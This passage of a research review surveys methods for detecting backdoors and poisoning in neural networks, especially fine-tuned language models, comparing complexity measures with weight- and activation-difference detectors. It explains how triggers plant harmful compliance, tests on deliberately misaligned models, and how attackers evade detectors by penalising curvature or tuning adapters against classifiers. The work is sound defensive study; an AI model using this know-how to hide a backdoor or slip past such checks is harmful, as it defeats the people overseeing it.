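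A narrow topic gives the clearest signal if the examiner guesses the right one, because every input may then contain the trigger. The best comparison is with closely matched topics, such as conversations about one politician and about others of similar fame. A rise in the effective parameter count may still be harmless, since a company's customer-service model should have learned something new about the company's products. Testing many topics also produces false alarms, about five for every 100 harmless topics if the false alarm rate is 5%.

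A quantity called susceptibility might reduce the computation that such searches need. *Structural Inference* (2025) describes one version as a kind of "rate of change" of the learning coefficient as the data shift towards a chosen set of texts. Researchers can calculate it from samples taken on the original data, so one run of the sampler could help rank many topics. An examiner could then question the model directly about the highest-ranked ones. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) also estimates susceptibility after the data have shifted away from the training distribution.

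## What the detection experiments found

Researchers have only rarely tried these measures as detectors. Local volume has had the most direct tests, and its first result was encouraging.

### A poisoned network with a smaller volume

Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one version normally and the other with an added loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate "poison" set of images. The poisoned version still learned its ordinary training images but made more mistakes on new ones.

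The poisoned network ended with a smaller local volume, as one would expect of a more complicated network. The difference appeared with and without preconditioning, and on both the clean training images and 1,024 held-out images that were not in the poison set. The result on the training images is the most interesting for an examiner, because the volume estimate revealed a difference in the weights even though the two networks behaved indistinguishably on those images.

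For much of the training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, until about step 30,000. Scherlis and Belrose attribute this to the poison term, which at first slowed all of the network's learning, so the network was simpler because it had learned less. Its volume fell below the normal network's at about the time it began to overfit. Someone who compared the two at step 20,000 would have picked the wrong one as more complex, even though they had the same architecture and number of training steps. Fine-tuning runs are often short, so a similar reversal could easily matter there.

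The poisoned network generalised badly, but it had no backdoor because there was no trigger. Testing it on new photographs would have revealed the problem, whereas a backdoored network classifies new photographs correctly unless they contain the trigger. Learning to generalise badly probably also changes far more of a network than adding a response to one trigger. The experiment is therefore good evidence that local volume can detect overfitting in one pair of networks, but only weak evidence that it could detect a backdoor.

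### Misaligned models and anomalous inputs

EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed the method, later tested it on two detection tasks. The idea was that small changes to the weights might more easily disrupt a model that was doing something complicated behind its normal behaviour.

One task used POSER, a benchmark for detecting language models that researchers have trained to be misaligned. The best method in the original POSER study adds random noise to a model's internal activity and flags the model whose outputs change more. EleutherAI repeated this at layer 15 with increasing amounts of noise. The misaligned models changed more than the aligned ones once the noise reached 14 on a scale that went up to 20.

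EleutherAI then changed the weights instead, moving along each of 25 random directions in weight space until the outputs had diverged by a set amount, such as 0.01 nats. On average, the misaligned models were slightly less sensitive to these changes than the aligned ones, so they had slightly larger volumes. This was the opposite of the prediction, and the difference was too small to separate the two groups well.

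EleutherAI was surprised that the two methods disagreed and tried to make them more alike. It used output divergence for both, instead of the original study's probability of the misaligned answer, and restricted the weight changes to layer 15. The results were still very different. The size of the disturbance may be part of the reason, because noise in the activations separated the models only when there was a lot of it, whereas 0.01 nats is a very small change in behaviour.

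The other task was mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging individual inputs that a model seems to process in an unusual way. The detector has a trusted set of normal inputs for comparison. EleutherAI calculated a local volume for each input and tried two ways of using it:

- The simpler score treated inputs with small volumes as anomalous. Its average AUROC was 0.380, which is worse than guessing.
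- The other score used a fixed set of random directions and recorded how far the weights had to move along each before the output for that input changed. It flagged inputs whose distances were unlike those of the trusted inputs. Its AUROC was 0.572.

A method that compares the model's activity on each input with its activity on similar inputs scored 0.762. The other nine methods scored between 0.58 and 0.74, so the volume scores were the two lowest. The 0.380 score covers eight datasets and the others cover ten, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

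Reversing the simpler score would raise it to 0.620, still well below 0.762, and an examiner would need some reason to reverse it before seeing the answers. In both tasks, the suspicious case tended to have the larger volume. Confidence might explain this, because it makes the output probabilities less sensitive to small weight changes. A simple and reliable hidden rule could therefore look more robust than ordinary behaviour. EleutherAI did not test this explanation.

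EleutherAI's explanation is that parameters are "inherently meaningless and uninterpretable" because they compress all of the training data together. The group became more pessimistic about local volume for both tasks, stopped working on it, and moved to data attribution, which studies how a model's behaviour depends on its training examples.

I think this explanation is too broad, because CLIBE, the detector built by Zeng and colleagues, also works by changing weights, and it found most of the backdoors in its tests. CLIBE searches for a change that produces a particular kind of error, whereas local volume averages over random directions that disturb everything at once. EleutherAI's results are therefore better evidence against using random directions than against examining weights.

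### Does a smaller volume mean a more complex network?

These failures would be less surprising if local volume were a poor measure of complexity. EleutherAI had found some evidence of this in an earlier experiment on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture to favour some functions over others.

The experiment began with untrained networks. Other researchers had found that these compute more complicated functions when they have more layers or larger weights. If volume measures complexity, those networks should have smaller volumes. EleutherAI measured 100 random networks for each combination of layer count, weight size and activation function, and did not find this pattern.

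EleutherAI then trained networks on modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Volumes generally fell during training, as they had for Scherlis and Belrose. Networks with ReLU and GELU units had similar volumes but learned differently. More of the GELU networks showed grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training data. Final volumes were not well correlated with how the networks learned, and EleutherAI concluded that a single number was unlikely to capture an architecture's biases.

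Researchers also disagree about how volume relates to training. According to the volume hypothesis, trained networks generalise well mainly because networks that generalise well occupy most of the weight space that fits the data, so training finds them for the same reason a random draw would. If this is right, an unusually small volume suggests that something in the data pushed the network into an unlikely region.

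Previous tests of the hypothesis had conflicting results. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the test that went against the hypothesis had used at most 32 training examples, while the one that supported it had used far more. They studied the range in between, using networks small enough that they could directly estimate how many weight settings gave each level of accuracy. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1.

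Their algorithm moves through weight space and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. It estimates how many networks have each combination from how strongly it has to avoid that combination. The table gives the results for their basic network on handwritten digits. The second column shows the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training images perfectly.

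| Training images | Typical perfect fit | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew, though not with every increase in size. For a deeper network, the advantage fell from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that the volume of good solutions matters more as data accumulate.

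This makes a small volume harder to interpret after fine-tuning on a small dataset, because the training method may have led the network to an unusual region. The comparison is loose, since fine-tuning starts from a trained network and uses ordinary weights. Pakman and colleagues also define the hypothesis differently. They ask how much of the weight space with perfect training accuracy also has good test accuracy, whereas Scherlis and Belrose compare the sizes of separate regions with low training loss. The new results therefore qualify the general idea more than they test local volume.

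### Scoring individual inputs

A more promising test of the learning coefficient used it to examine individual inputs instead of whole models. *Interpreting Complexity* (2025) splits the usual estimate into a separate score for each input. As before, the sampler draws weights near the trained ones, and an input's score is proportional to the average rise in the loss on that input. A high score means that small changes to the weights easily disrupt the network's answer.

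The researchers began with a digit classifier that had memorised false labels for 10% of its training images. These images had clearly higher scores than the correctly labelled ones. A simple classifier that used the loss at every step of the sampler, rather than the average loss, identified the false labels with over 95% accuracy. In a network trained only on correct labels, misshapen and ambiguous digits had the highest scores.

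They then fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model, on simple children's stories mixed with a few "trojans", each an unusual opening followed by an out-of-place ending. In one, a sentence about Bobby buying a balloon continued with a long string of encoded text. The four trojans in the published table scored between 270 and 364, and the seven ordinary stories scored between 170 and 217.

This is the closest of the volume-based experiments to a real backdoor in a fine-tuned language model. But it used only eleven examples, and the researchers could see the scores before choosing a threshold between the groups. They acknowledge that simpler methods based on the gradient for each input can also catch such obvious trojans.

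The starting losses in the table are also puzzling, because a memorised sequence should be easy to predict. The balloon trojan has a loss of 10.1 before the sampler moves, the highest of the eleven. If that is an average per token in nats, the model predicted the sequence little better than by guessing at random from its vocabulary. In that case, high scores might reflect how strange the text is as much as whether the model memorised it.

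The method also requires the examiner to have the trojans already. That is realistic for an organisation checking its own fine-tuning data, but not for someone who has only downloaded a model. Even with the data, the examiner might miss a backdoor built from many examples that teach one consistent rule, because such a backdoor may be much less fragile than a sequence memorised on its own.

Harmless skills can also score highly. In a small transformer that had learned both modular addition and modular multiplication, multiplying two-digit numbers scored far higher than any addition. The scores seem to reflect how delicate a computation is, and a legitimate skill can be as delicate as a memorised phrase.

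Maximal data dimensionality also measures how much a network treats an input as a special case. Along any direction in the network's hidden activity, the input accounts for some share of the total squared activity over all inputs, and the score is the largest such share. It is 1 if the input has a direction to itself, and close to 0 if it shares every direction with many others.

One researcher tested the measure on handwritten digits, partly hoping that understanding memorisation would help detect backdoors. Training images that the network misclassified did not have unusual scores. The overall pattern of scores also hardly changed between the randomly initialised network and the trained one, which is discouraging for a measure meant to reveal what training added.

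Algebra explains part of this. An input's score equals its diagonal entry in the hat matrix of an ordinary regression on the hidden activity, so the scores always add up to the number of independent directions in that activity. If a layer has 64 independent directions, the scores add up to 64 whether or not the network has a backdoor. The labels affect the scores only through the hidden activity, so there is no particular reason for a misclassified image to stand out. A backdoor could change how the total is divided between inputs, but the examiner would need triggered inputs to see this.

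### Changes in the learning coefficient without a new mechanism

Comparing learning coefficients before and after fine-tuning makes sense only if the coefficient changes mainly when the network builds something new. In a 2026 blog post, one researcher tested this on a tiny network that compresses several features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. During training, the network may suddenly start to use both dimensions fully, and the effective rank of its weights then jumps from about 1.8 to 2.

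Of 20 training runs with different random starting weights, only about a quarter had a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the coefficient was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen moments. This gives some support to the idea that the coefficient responds to a change in how the network computes. However, the coefficient did not mark a much earlier change, at around step 700, when the network began to represent individual features.

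The researcher then made the inputs less sparse, so that the network kept exactly two features and had no such transition. The coefficient drifted about three times as much during training as in the standard setting. A large change therefore did not mean that a new mechanism had formed.

This evidence comes from a single post about a toy network with no planted backdoor. It still illustrates a problem for before-and-after tests, because drift from ordinary training could easily be larger than the effect of a small mechanism. A benign fine-tune would be a useful comparison only if it drifted by a similar amount, and the variation between runs suggests that one benign model would not be enough to show this.

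### Tests with real triggers

Several studies have measured complexity or curvature in models with real triggers, mostly image classifiers. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, one of the earlier studies, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) examined how a classifier changes as it gradually learns a backdoor. They multiplied the loss on the poisoned examples by a weight between 0, where the classifier ignored them, and 1, where each counted as much as a clean example. They then plotted the loss on triggered test images against this weight and called the graph a backdoor learning curve. A steep early fall in the curve means the classifier learns the backdoor easily.

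Flexible classifiers had steeper curves than those with a strong penalty on large weights. At some penalty settings, a classifier was accurate on clean images but hardly learned the backdoor. Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two pre-trained image networks of different sizes for ten passes over a dataset in which 5% of the images were poisoned. The backdoor worked on 42% of triggered images in the smaller network and 72% in the larger one, while both classified at least 95% of clean images correctly.

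Cinà and colleagues also tracked the classifiers' weights. In linear classifiers, the weights grew as the classifiers learned the backdoor, which the researchers interpret as an increase in complexity. In a flexible nonlinear classifier, the weights did not need to grow. The researchers conclude that a classifier has to become more complex to learn a backdoor unless it is already highly complex.

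This is the nearest thing to direct support for the hypothesis that a backdoor raises complexity, but the exception for flexible models may matter more. A large language model is extremely flexible, so by this reasoning it could learn a backdoor with little measurable change. The size of the weights is also not an effective parameter count. In ridge regression, one of the linear methods Cinà and colleagues used, relabelling the same images could make the weights grow without changing the curvature count. They did not apply their weight measures to neural networks, because the effect of a weight there depends on its layer.

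In a 2024 study, Karim and colleagues measured curvature in neural networks with real triggers. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was between 514 and 718 for eight kinds of backdoor, and they found that backdoored networks were sharper than a benign one. The difference became clear only late in training, once the networks had learned both the normal task and the backdoor.

They also report the total curvature, the sum of all the eigenvalues. For a network whose backdoor was triggered by a small patch, the largest eigenvalue was 574 and the total was 6,626. After they removed the backdoor, these fell to 2.8 and 17. As with the networks in their 2023 study, the effective parameter count may have fallen much less than the curvature. If no eigenvalue is negative and the prior strength is 1, the count was between about 12 and 6,050 before removal and between about 5 and 15 afterwards, depending on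 whether the rest of the curvature was concentrated in a few steep directions or spread over many shallow ones. These ranges overlap, so one cannot tell from the published figures whether the count fell.

An attacker might also be able to hide the curvature. Karim and colleagues tested an attacker who penalised curvature while installing the backdoor. With the strongest penalty they tried, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 76%, and accuracy on clean images fell by only about one percentage point. Many attackers would probably accept the lower success rate in return for a network that looks normal.

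*BackdoorBench* disagrees with Karim and colleagues about the curvature of backdoored networks on clean images, and also about the effect of adversarial neuron pruning, a defence that removes the units most easily disturbed by changes to the weights. Karim and colleagues found that pruning reduced the largest eigenvalue from 574 to 8.4 for the patch trigger, while *BackdoorBench* found that it made networks sharper on both clean and triggered images. The *BackdoorBench* researchers consider sharpness useful for distinguishing attacks and defences, but say that measuring it accurately needs more work. Curvature is not yet ready to serve as a detector, because the two studies used the same architecture and dataset but disagree about the direction of the change.

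The closest test on language models is by Zeng and colleagues, who compared ten backdoored text classifiers with ten benign ones and found that the backdoored models had the flatter loss after CLIBE's weight changes. The comparison covered about 1.8 million weights and used the sum of the squared eigenvalues, because calculating each eigenvalue would have taken too long. This sum is a poor substitute for an effective parameter count, because one eigenvalue of 10 gives the same sum as 100 eigenvalues of 1. With a prior strength of 1, the single eigenvalue contributes 0.91 effective parameters, while the 100 eigenvalues contribute 50 in total.

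A limited search found no study that measured the learning coefficient or local volume of a fine-tuned language model with a triggered backdoor and compared it with a matched benign fine-tune. No one seems to have done the most important experiment for the hypothesis.

Such an experiment would need to vary how the backdoor was installed. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found that existing detectors do well on standard benchmarks, but that backdoors are significantly harder to detect when the attacker trains the model on poisoned data either more gently or more aggressively than usual. Scherlis and Belrose's reversal at step 30,000 is a reason to expect volume measures to be sensitive to training intensity too.

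The table lists the main experiments.

| Setting | Measure | Comparison | Result | Real trigger? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scherlis and Belrose: image classifier trained to generalise badly | Local volume | Normally trained network | Larger until about step 30,000, then smaller | No |
| EleutherAI: POSER language models | Local volume | Aligned models | Slightly larger, with poor discrimination | No, deliberate misalignment |
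| EleutherAI: anomalous inputs | Local volume for each input | Method based on activity | AUROC of 0.380 and 0.572, against 0.762 | Scored inputs, not whole models |
| EleutherAI: untrained networks and modular addition | Local volume | Other architectures and weight sizes | Did not follow expected complexity or predict learning | No |
| *Interpreting Complexity*: GPT-Neo with memorised trojans | Learning coefficient for each input | Ordinary stories | All four trojans scored higher | Yes, but the examiner must have the inputs |
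| One researcher's post: toy network | Learning coefficient | Setting with no transition | About three times more drift without the transition | No |
| Cinà and colleagues: linear and kernel classifiers | Size of the weights | Same classifier without the poison | Grew unless the classifier was already flexible | Yes |
| Karim and colleagues: image classifiers | Hessian eigenvalues | Benign network | Higher | Yes |
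| *BackdoorBench*: image classifiers | Hessian eigenvalues | Clean and triggered images | Mostly flat on clean images, mixed on triggered ones | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues: text classifiers with altered weights | Sum of squared eigenvalues | Benign models altered in the same way | Lower | Yes |
| Fine-tuned language model with a backdoor | Learning coefficient or local volume | Matched benign fine-tune | No study found | Not applicable |

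## Measuring the change in weights and activations directly

An examiner who has the base model can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and count the independent directions in the difference. This can reveal changes that the examiner would miss by estimating a total for each model and subtracting the totals. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix in a language model will usually have 4,096 independent directions both before and after fine-tuning, so subtracting the totals gives zero even if fine-tuning changed the matrix along one direction. Counting the directions in the weight difference gives the correct answer of one.

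### Three ways to count dimensions

Singular value decomposition splits the change in a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. When the activity entering the matrix points along a part's input direction, that part adds activity along its output direction in proportion to its strength. Suppose a change has singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1.

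The numerical rank is the number of singular values above a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5 it is 4, and with a cutoff of 2 it is 1. Full fine-tuning slightly changes almost every weight, so without a cutoff nearly every matrix would have the maximum rank.

The entropy-based effective rank needs no cutoff. Dividing each singular value by their total, 13, gives one share of 0.77 and three of 0.077. The effective rank is *e* raised to the entropy of these shares:

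e<sup>−(0.77 ln 0.77 + 3 × 0.077 ln 0.077)</sup> = e<sup>0.794</sup> ≈ 2.21

The participation ratio gives more weight to the largest singular values by squaring them all first:

(10² + 1² + 1² + 1²)² / (10⁴ + 1⁴ + 1⁴ + 1⁴) = 103²/10,003 ≈ 1.06

If the four singular values were equal, all three measures would give 4 (with a low enough cutoff). Conventions for computing the shares vary. Using squared singular values reduces the effective rank in the example from 2.21 to 1.18, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

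The next table shows what happens when a backdoor adds one direction to a harmless change that had three.

| Change | Singular values | Numerical rank (cutoff 0.5) | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless change with one strong direction | 10, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.76 | 1.04 |
| The same with a weak backdoor | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.21 | 1.06 |
| Harmless change with equal directions | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
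| The same with a strong backdoor | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.21 | 1.06 |

A strong backdoor lowers two of the three measures even though it adds a dimension. An examiner therefore can't assume that a poisoned model will have a higher effective rank than a clean one.

Rank also differs from parameter count. A rank-one change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,191 independent parameters. A single mechanism may also involve many matrices, as the backdoors in Karayalçin and colleagues' image networks did.

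### How few dimensions fine-tuning needs

The figure of 200 directions comes from *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020). It is the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. A task's intrinsic dimension is the size of the smallest random subspace of the weights in which fine-tuning still succeeds. To find it, a researcher picks random directions in weight space, trains only the distances to move along them, and adds directions until the model does well enough.

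Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions after the same number of pre-training updates. This is probably because a larger model has more ways to solve the task, so a small random subspace is more likely to contain one of them.

Intrinsic dimension is closely linked to effective parameter counts. If a linear task places 200 independent conditions on the weights, a random subspace of 200 dimensions will almost certainly contain a solution, and a smaller one almost certainly won't. The intrinsic dimension therefore estimates how many conditions the task imposes. But it is a property of a task and a base model, so an examiner who has only the fine-tuned model can't calculate it. Even with the data, an examiner who uses the usual target of 90% of full performance could miss a backdoor. If 250 of 10,000 examples contain the trigger, a model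 can get 90% of the 10,000 right without learning the backdoor.

A weight change with low intrinsic dimension can still have high rank. Moving along one random direction in weight space changes every entry of every matrix, and the change in each matrix typically has full rank.

Low-rank adapters explicitly limit the rank of the change to a weight matrix. LoRA, the most common kind, represents this change as the product of a tall, narrow matrix *B* and a short, wide matrix *A*. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the change has rank at most 8. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

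An adapter's numerical rank therefore mostly reflects a setting that its trainer chose. A poisoned adapter and a benign one with the same setting will usually have the same rank, so only their singular directions and the relative sizes of their singular values can distinguish them.

### Why one direction can be enough

A rank-one change with strength σ, input direction *v* and output direction *u* adds

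σ(*v* · *x*)*u*

to the output of a layer whose input activity is *x*. If *v* matches the activity that a trigger produces, the change does almost nothing on clean inputs, where *v* · *x* is close to zero. On a triggered input it pushes the activity along *u*, which later layers may already treat as a signal to comply with a request. Making σ ten times larger makes the push ten times larger and leaves the rank at one.

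A harmless change can have the same form. For example, *v* could respond to questions in French and *u* could make the model answer in French. Rank doesn't depend on which behaviour a direction controls, so it can't measure harm.

*Watch the Weights* briefly derives how such changes arise. If gradient descent trains one weight matrix on a single fixed input, every step changes the matrix by some output direction times that input direction. The sum of the steps therefore has rank one, however long training lasts and whatever the target output. By the same argument, *n* different inputs produce a change of rank at most *n*. If 250 poisoned examples all produce nearly the same activations when the trigger appears, they may add little more than one substantial direction, just as a consistent rule adds only one classical degree of freedom.

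### Using the changed directions as an alarm

The method in *Watch the Weights*, called WeightWatch, uses the directions without trying to count them:

1. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's for two matrices, the last one in the attention part and the last one in the feed-forward part.
2. Find the 20 strongest output directions of each difference.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the range of alignments between its activity and each direction.
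4. Flag any later input whose activity falls outside one of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.

The examiner needs both sets of weights and some ordinary text, but not the trigger or the training data. However, WeightWatch flags individual inputs rather than whole models, so it won't flag anything if no input contains the trigger. It therefore suits a company monitoring a model in use better than one deciding whether to download it.

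The researchers tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type on 7-billion-parameter models whose backdoors made them comply with harmful requests. In eight combinations, WeightWatch flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered conversations by the time the model had answered. Its false alarm rate was below 1% on both ordinary conversations and exam questions.

In the ninth combination, an adapter with three alternative triggers, it flagged only 67%. The researchers suspect that two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations, which would have widened the normal ranges. When they repeated the experiment with rarer words, the share flagged before the model answered rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 70%, so common trigger words can explain only part of the problem.

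Subtracting the base model's weights greatly improved detection. When the researchers instead used the strongest directions of the fine-tuned weights themselves on five of the models, they caught every triggered prompt in two, but only between 6% and 41% in the other three, with a false alarm rate of about 10%. With subtraction, the method caught at least 98.7% in all five.

Measuring the size of the change in activations did not work as well as measuring its direction. In one of the five models, an alarm based on size flagged 11.5% of harmful requests with the trigger and 71.6% of harmful requests without it. Fine-tuning had taught this model both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger, and the refusal training had changed its activations more.

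WeightWatch also responds to harmless training. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model that other researchers had trained to forget the books. In ordinary assistant models, some of the strongest directions responded to emojis, mathematics or prompts for an image generator.

The number of directions connected with a subject did not match the amount of training on it. In OLMo, a model with public training data, politics made up 3.7% of the examples in one stage of fine-tuning and 1.7% in another, but none of the directions' descriptions mentioned it. Prompts for the image generator made up about 0.1% of each stage and appeared in three descriptions. The descriptions were AI-written summaries of at most ten words, so they could easily have missed a subject. Still, the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about using the number of changed directions to measure what a model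 learned.

### Classifiers trained on adapters

Another approach is to collect many benign and backdoored adapters and train a classifier to distinguish them. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built PADBench, a benchmark of 13,300 adapters, for this purpose. The triggers include a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. Most conditions have 250 benign and 250 backdoored adapters.

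The PEFTGuard detector takes the raw changes to two of the attention matrices in every layer. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this is about a billion numbers, which a small neural network uses to classify the adapter. The examiner needs only the suspect adapter and an already trained classifier.

When the training and test adapters came from the same condition, PEFTGuard was 98% to 100% accurate, and 100 training adapters were enough for 97%. It did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. After training on the rare-word attack alone, it was 50% accurate on each of the other three, no better than guessing. Part of the problem was the threshold. A classifier trained on the biblical style ranked adapters fairly well on the sentence-structure attack, with an AUROC of 0.849, but was still only 50% accurate. Sun and colleagues raised accuracy on the fourth attack to 90% to 95% by training on the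 other three with a method designed for transfer.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj et al., 2026) replaces the raw weights with measures similar to those at the start of this section. It splits each attention matrix by head and calculates 16 numbers for each part, including the eight largest singular values, the effective rank and the stable rank. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, so singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.03. A linear classifier then combines the roughly 49,000 numbers for each adapter.

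The main test used attacks that were not in the training data. Z-PEFT had an average AUROC of 0.943, against 0.840 for PEFTGuard. An earlier detector, WSD, scored 0.468, which is no better than guessing. WSD summarises a single layer with five numbers and is the closest of the three to a single count for the whole change.

Z-PEFT's lead over PEFTGuard is less certain than it appears from these figures. Pitzalis and colleagues limited PEFTGuard to 24 hours of training, in which it completed fewer than three passes over the data. The version that Sun and colleagues designed for transfer had an average AUROC of 0.963 on the same four attacks, slightly higher than Z-PEFT's. Z-PEFT's clear advantage is that it needs less time and storage. Extracting the numbers and training the classifier took about 31 minutes, and its data for 850 adapters filled 164 megabytes instead of more than three terabytes.

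Z-PEFT did worse on other unfamiliar adapters. Its AUROC fell to 0.635 for a backdoor triggered by a single strange word, although the training data included another backdoor built from the same kind of instructions. When Pitzalis and colleagues left all adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training, out of the training data, the AUROC on those adapters was 0.263. PEFTGuard, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, had an AUROC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA adapters, so it ranked every backdoored adapter as less suspicious than every benign one.

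An attacker can also try to evade a classifier. Sun and colleagues tested attackers who trained their own copy of PEFTGuard and adjusted their adapters to fool it. They conclude that evasion seriously damages the adapter, but some of their results look more favorable to the attacker. In one test, 65% of the adapters escaped detection with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs, and the average attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 79%. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test an attacker who imitates the singular values of benign adapters.

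### Tracking activity across updates

An examiner can also compare the two models' internal activations on the same inputs. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents one such method, MIST, for image classifiers. Its "spectra" are histograms of the values in one late layer, not singular values, so MIST measures how far activations have shifted and does not count dimensions.

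MIST first measures how much harmless fine-tuning normally shifts the histograms. The defender splits the original training data in half, trains a network on one half and fine-tunes it on the other, and repeats this with different splits until there are 15 pairs of networks. For each class, the defender measures the distance between the histograms before and after fine-tuning. A new update is suspicious if its distances are very unlikely given those of the 15 harmless pairs.

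MIST was 95% accurate on average across four image datasets and eight kinds of backdoor, and it raised no false alarms. The best of three competing detectors was 75% accurate. MIST uses only clean images, whereas Kumar's sparse autoencoders needed triggered prompts to find the right feature. Its success is further evidence that backdoors often leave some trace in a network's activity on clean inputs.

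The trace was harder to isolate after one more round of harmless fine-tuning, and accuracy fell to 89%. The drop came mainly from false alarms, and the published accuracies imply that about six in 40 clean updates were wrongly flagged. Pasini and colleagues suggest recalculating the baseline whenever trusted data become available.

MIST assumes that the new data resemble the old. A fine-tune for a new task could shift the histograms much more than the 15 harmless pairs did, and MIST would probably flag it. The method also requires the original training data and 15 networks trained from scratch, so it can't be used in this form on large language models. Fine-tuning an existing base model 15 times on harmless data would be more realistic, though nobody has shown that it works as well.

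### Where weight signatures fail

In the final layer of an image classifier, each class has its own set of weights. Earlier research found that in classifiers with a backdoor, the weights for the attacker's chosen class were noticeably larger on average than the others. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same difference in models that check programs for security flaws or identify duplicate code. The triggers were harmless-looking changes to the program, such as a line that has no effect.

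They found no such shift in any of the models. The backdoors worked, with success rates between 97% and 100% for duplicate code. In another experiment, they trained only the final layer, so whatever the model learned about the trigger had to be in the weights they were examining. The distributions for the two classes still looked alike, although the backdoors succeeded more than 60% of the time.

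Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread a backdoor over more weights and that subtle triggers need only small changes. A more basic limitation is that a distribution of weights ignores their arrangement. The weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same distribution but respond to opposite patterns. The study is strong evidence against this signature but much weaker evidence against weight analysis in general, because it did not subtract the base model's weights or examine directions.

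TrojAI, a larger competition-based programme on backdoor detection, reached a similar conclusion about scale. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the programme. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes weight analysis as fast and most effective on smaller models when the examiner has a reference set of similar models. On large models, the signs of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Searching backwards for the trigger took much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked for images often failed for language.

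These findings seem to conflict with the near-perfect results on adapters for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Adapters are probably easier to examine because they contain only the change, so the examiner does not have to find a small alteration among billions of pre-trained weights. PADBench also supplies hundreds of similar adapters for comparison. WeightWatch's poor results without the base model also suggest that isolating the change makes detection easier.

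### Added capacity or the marks of a recipe

A detector can separate poisoned adapters from benign ones without measuring added capacity. Training on unusual text paired with different answers changes the weights in detectable ways, whether or not the model acquires a working backdoor.

The AdaLoRA results in PADBench are the best evidence that this happens. The backdoors in those adapters worked only 11.2% of the time, yet PEFTGuard detected 100% of them when its training data included other AdaLoRA adapters. A measure of working backdoor capacity should be much lower for these adapters than for the ordinary LoRA adapters trained on the same kind of data, whose backdoors worked 92.6% of the time. Sun and colleagues nevertheless count the detection of AdaLoRA backdoors as a strength, since even a weak backdoor can be dangerous.

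The reversed scores on AdaLoRA also fit this explanation. Both classifiers had learned what poisoning looks like after one kind of training, and the pattern reversed after another. They may still have been responding to real dimensions, because a strong new direction can raise or lower the effective rank depending on the rest of the change. Either way, an examiner could not interpret the score without knowing how the attacker had trained the adapter.

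WeightWatch's detection rate also depends on how the model was fine-tuned, even though the method isn't trained on labelled backdoors. In an earlier version of the experiments, the researchers fully fine-tuned models on a smaller and less consistent dataset, and the method flagged 56% of conversations with a two-word trigger. After they improved the data and retrained, it flagged 100%. The second test is probably fairer because the newer models were more coherent, but in practice the attacker chooses the training data.

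Z-PEFT transferred well between most attacks and between adapters with very different ranks, which is some evidence that it learned a more general pattern than the details of each recipe. Finding out what that pattern represents would require adapters trained on triggered text with normal answers, like the controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues used. If the detectors also flagged those adapters, they would be responding to the unusual text rather than the backdoor.

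### Comparison with effective parameter counts

Direct measurements of the change have much better detection results so far than effective parameter counts do.

| Method | What the examiner needs | Favourable test | Harder test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WeightWatch (*Watch the Weights*) | Base model, ordinary text and a triggered input | Flags 93–100% of triggered conversations | 67% with three alternative triggers |
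| PEFTGuard (Sun and colleagues) | At least 100 labelled adapters | 98–100% accuracy | 50% accuracy on AdaLoRA after training on LoRA |
| Z-PEFT (Pitzalis and colleagues) | Hundreds of labelled adapters | AUROC of 0.943 on new attacks | AUROC of 0.263 on AdaLoRA |
| MIST (Pasini and colleagues) | Clean earlier model and its training data | 95% accuracy | 89% after another harmless update |
| Local volume | Suspect model, comparison model and inputs | Separates one pair of image classifiers | AUROC of 0.380 and 0.572 on anomalous inputs |

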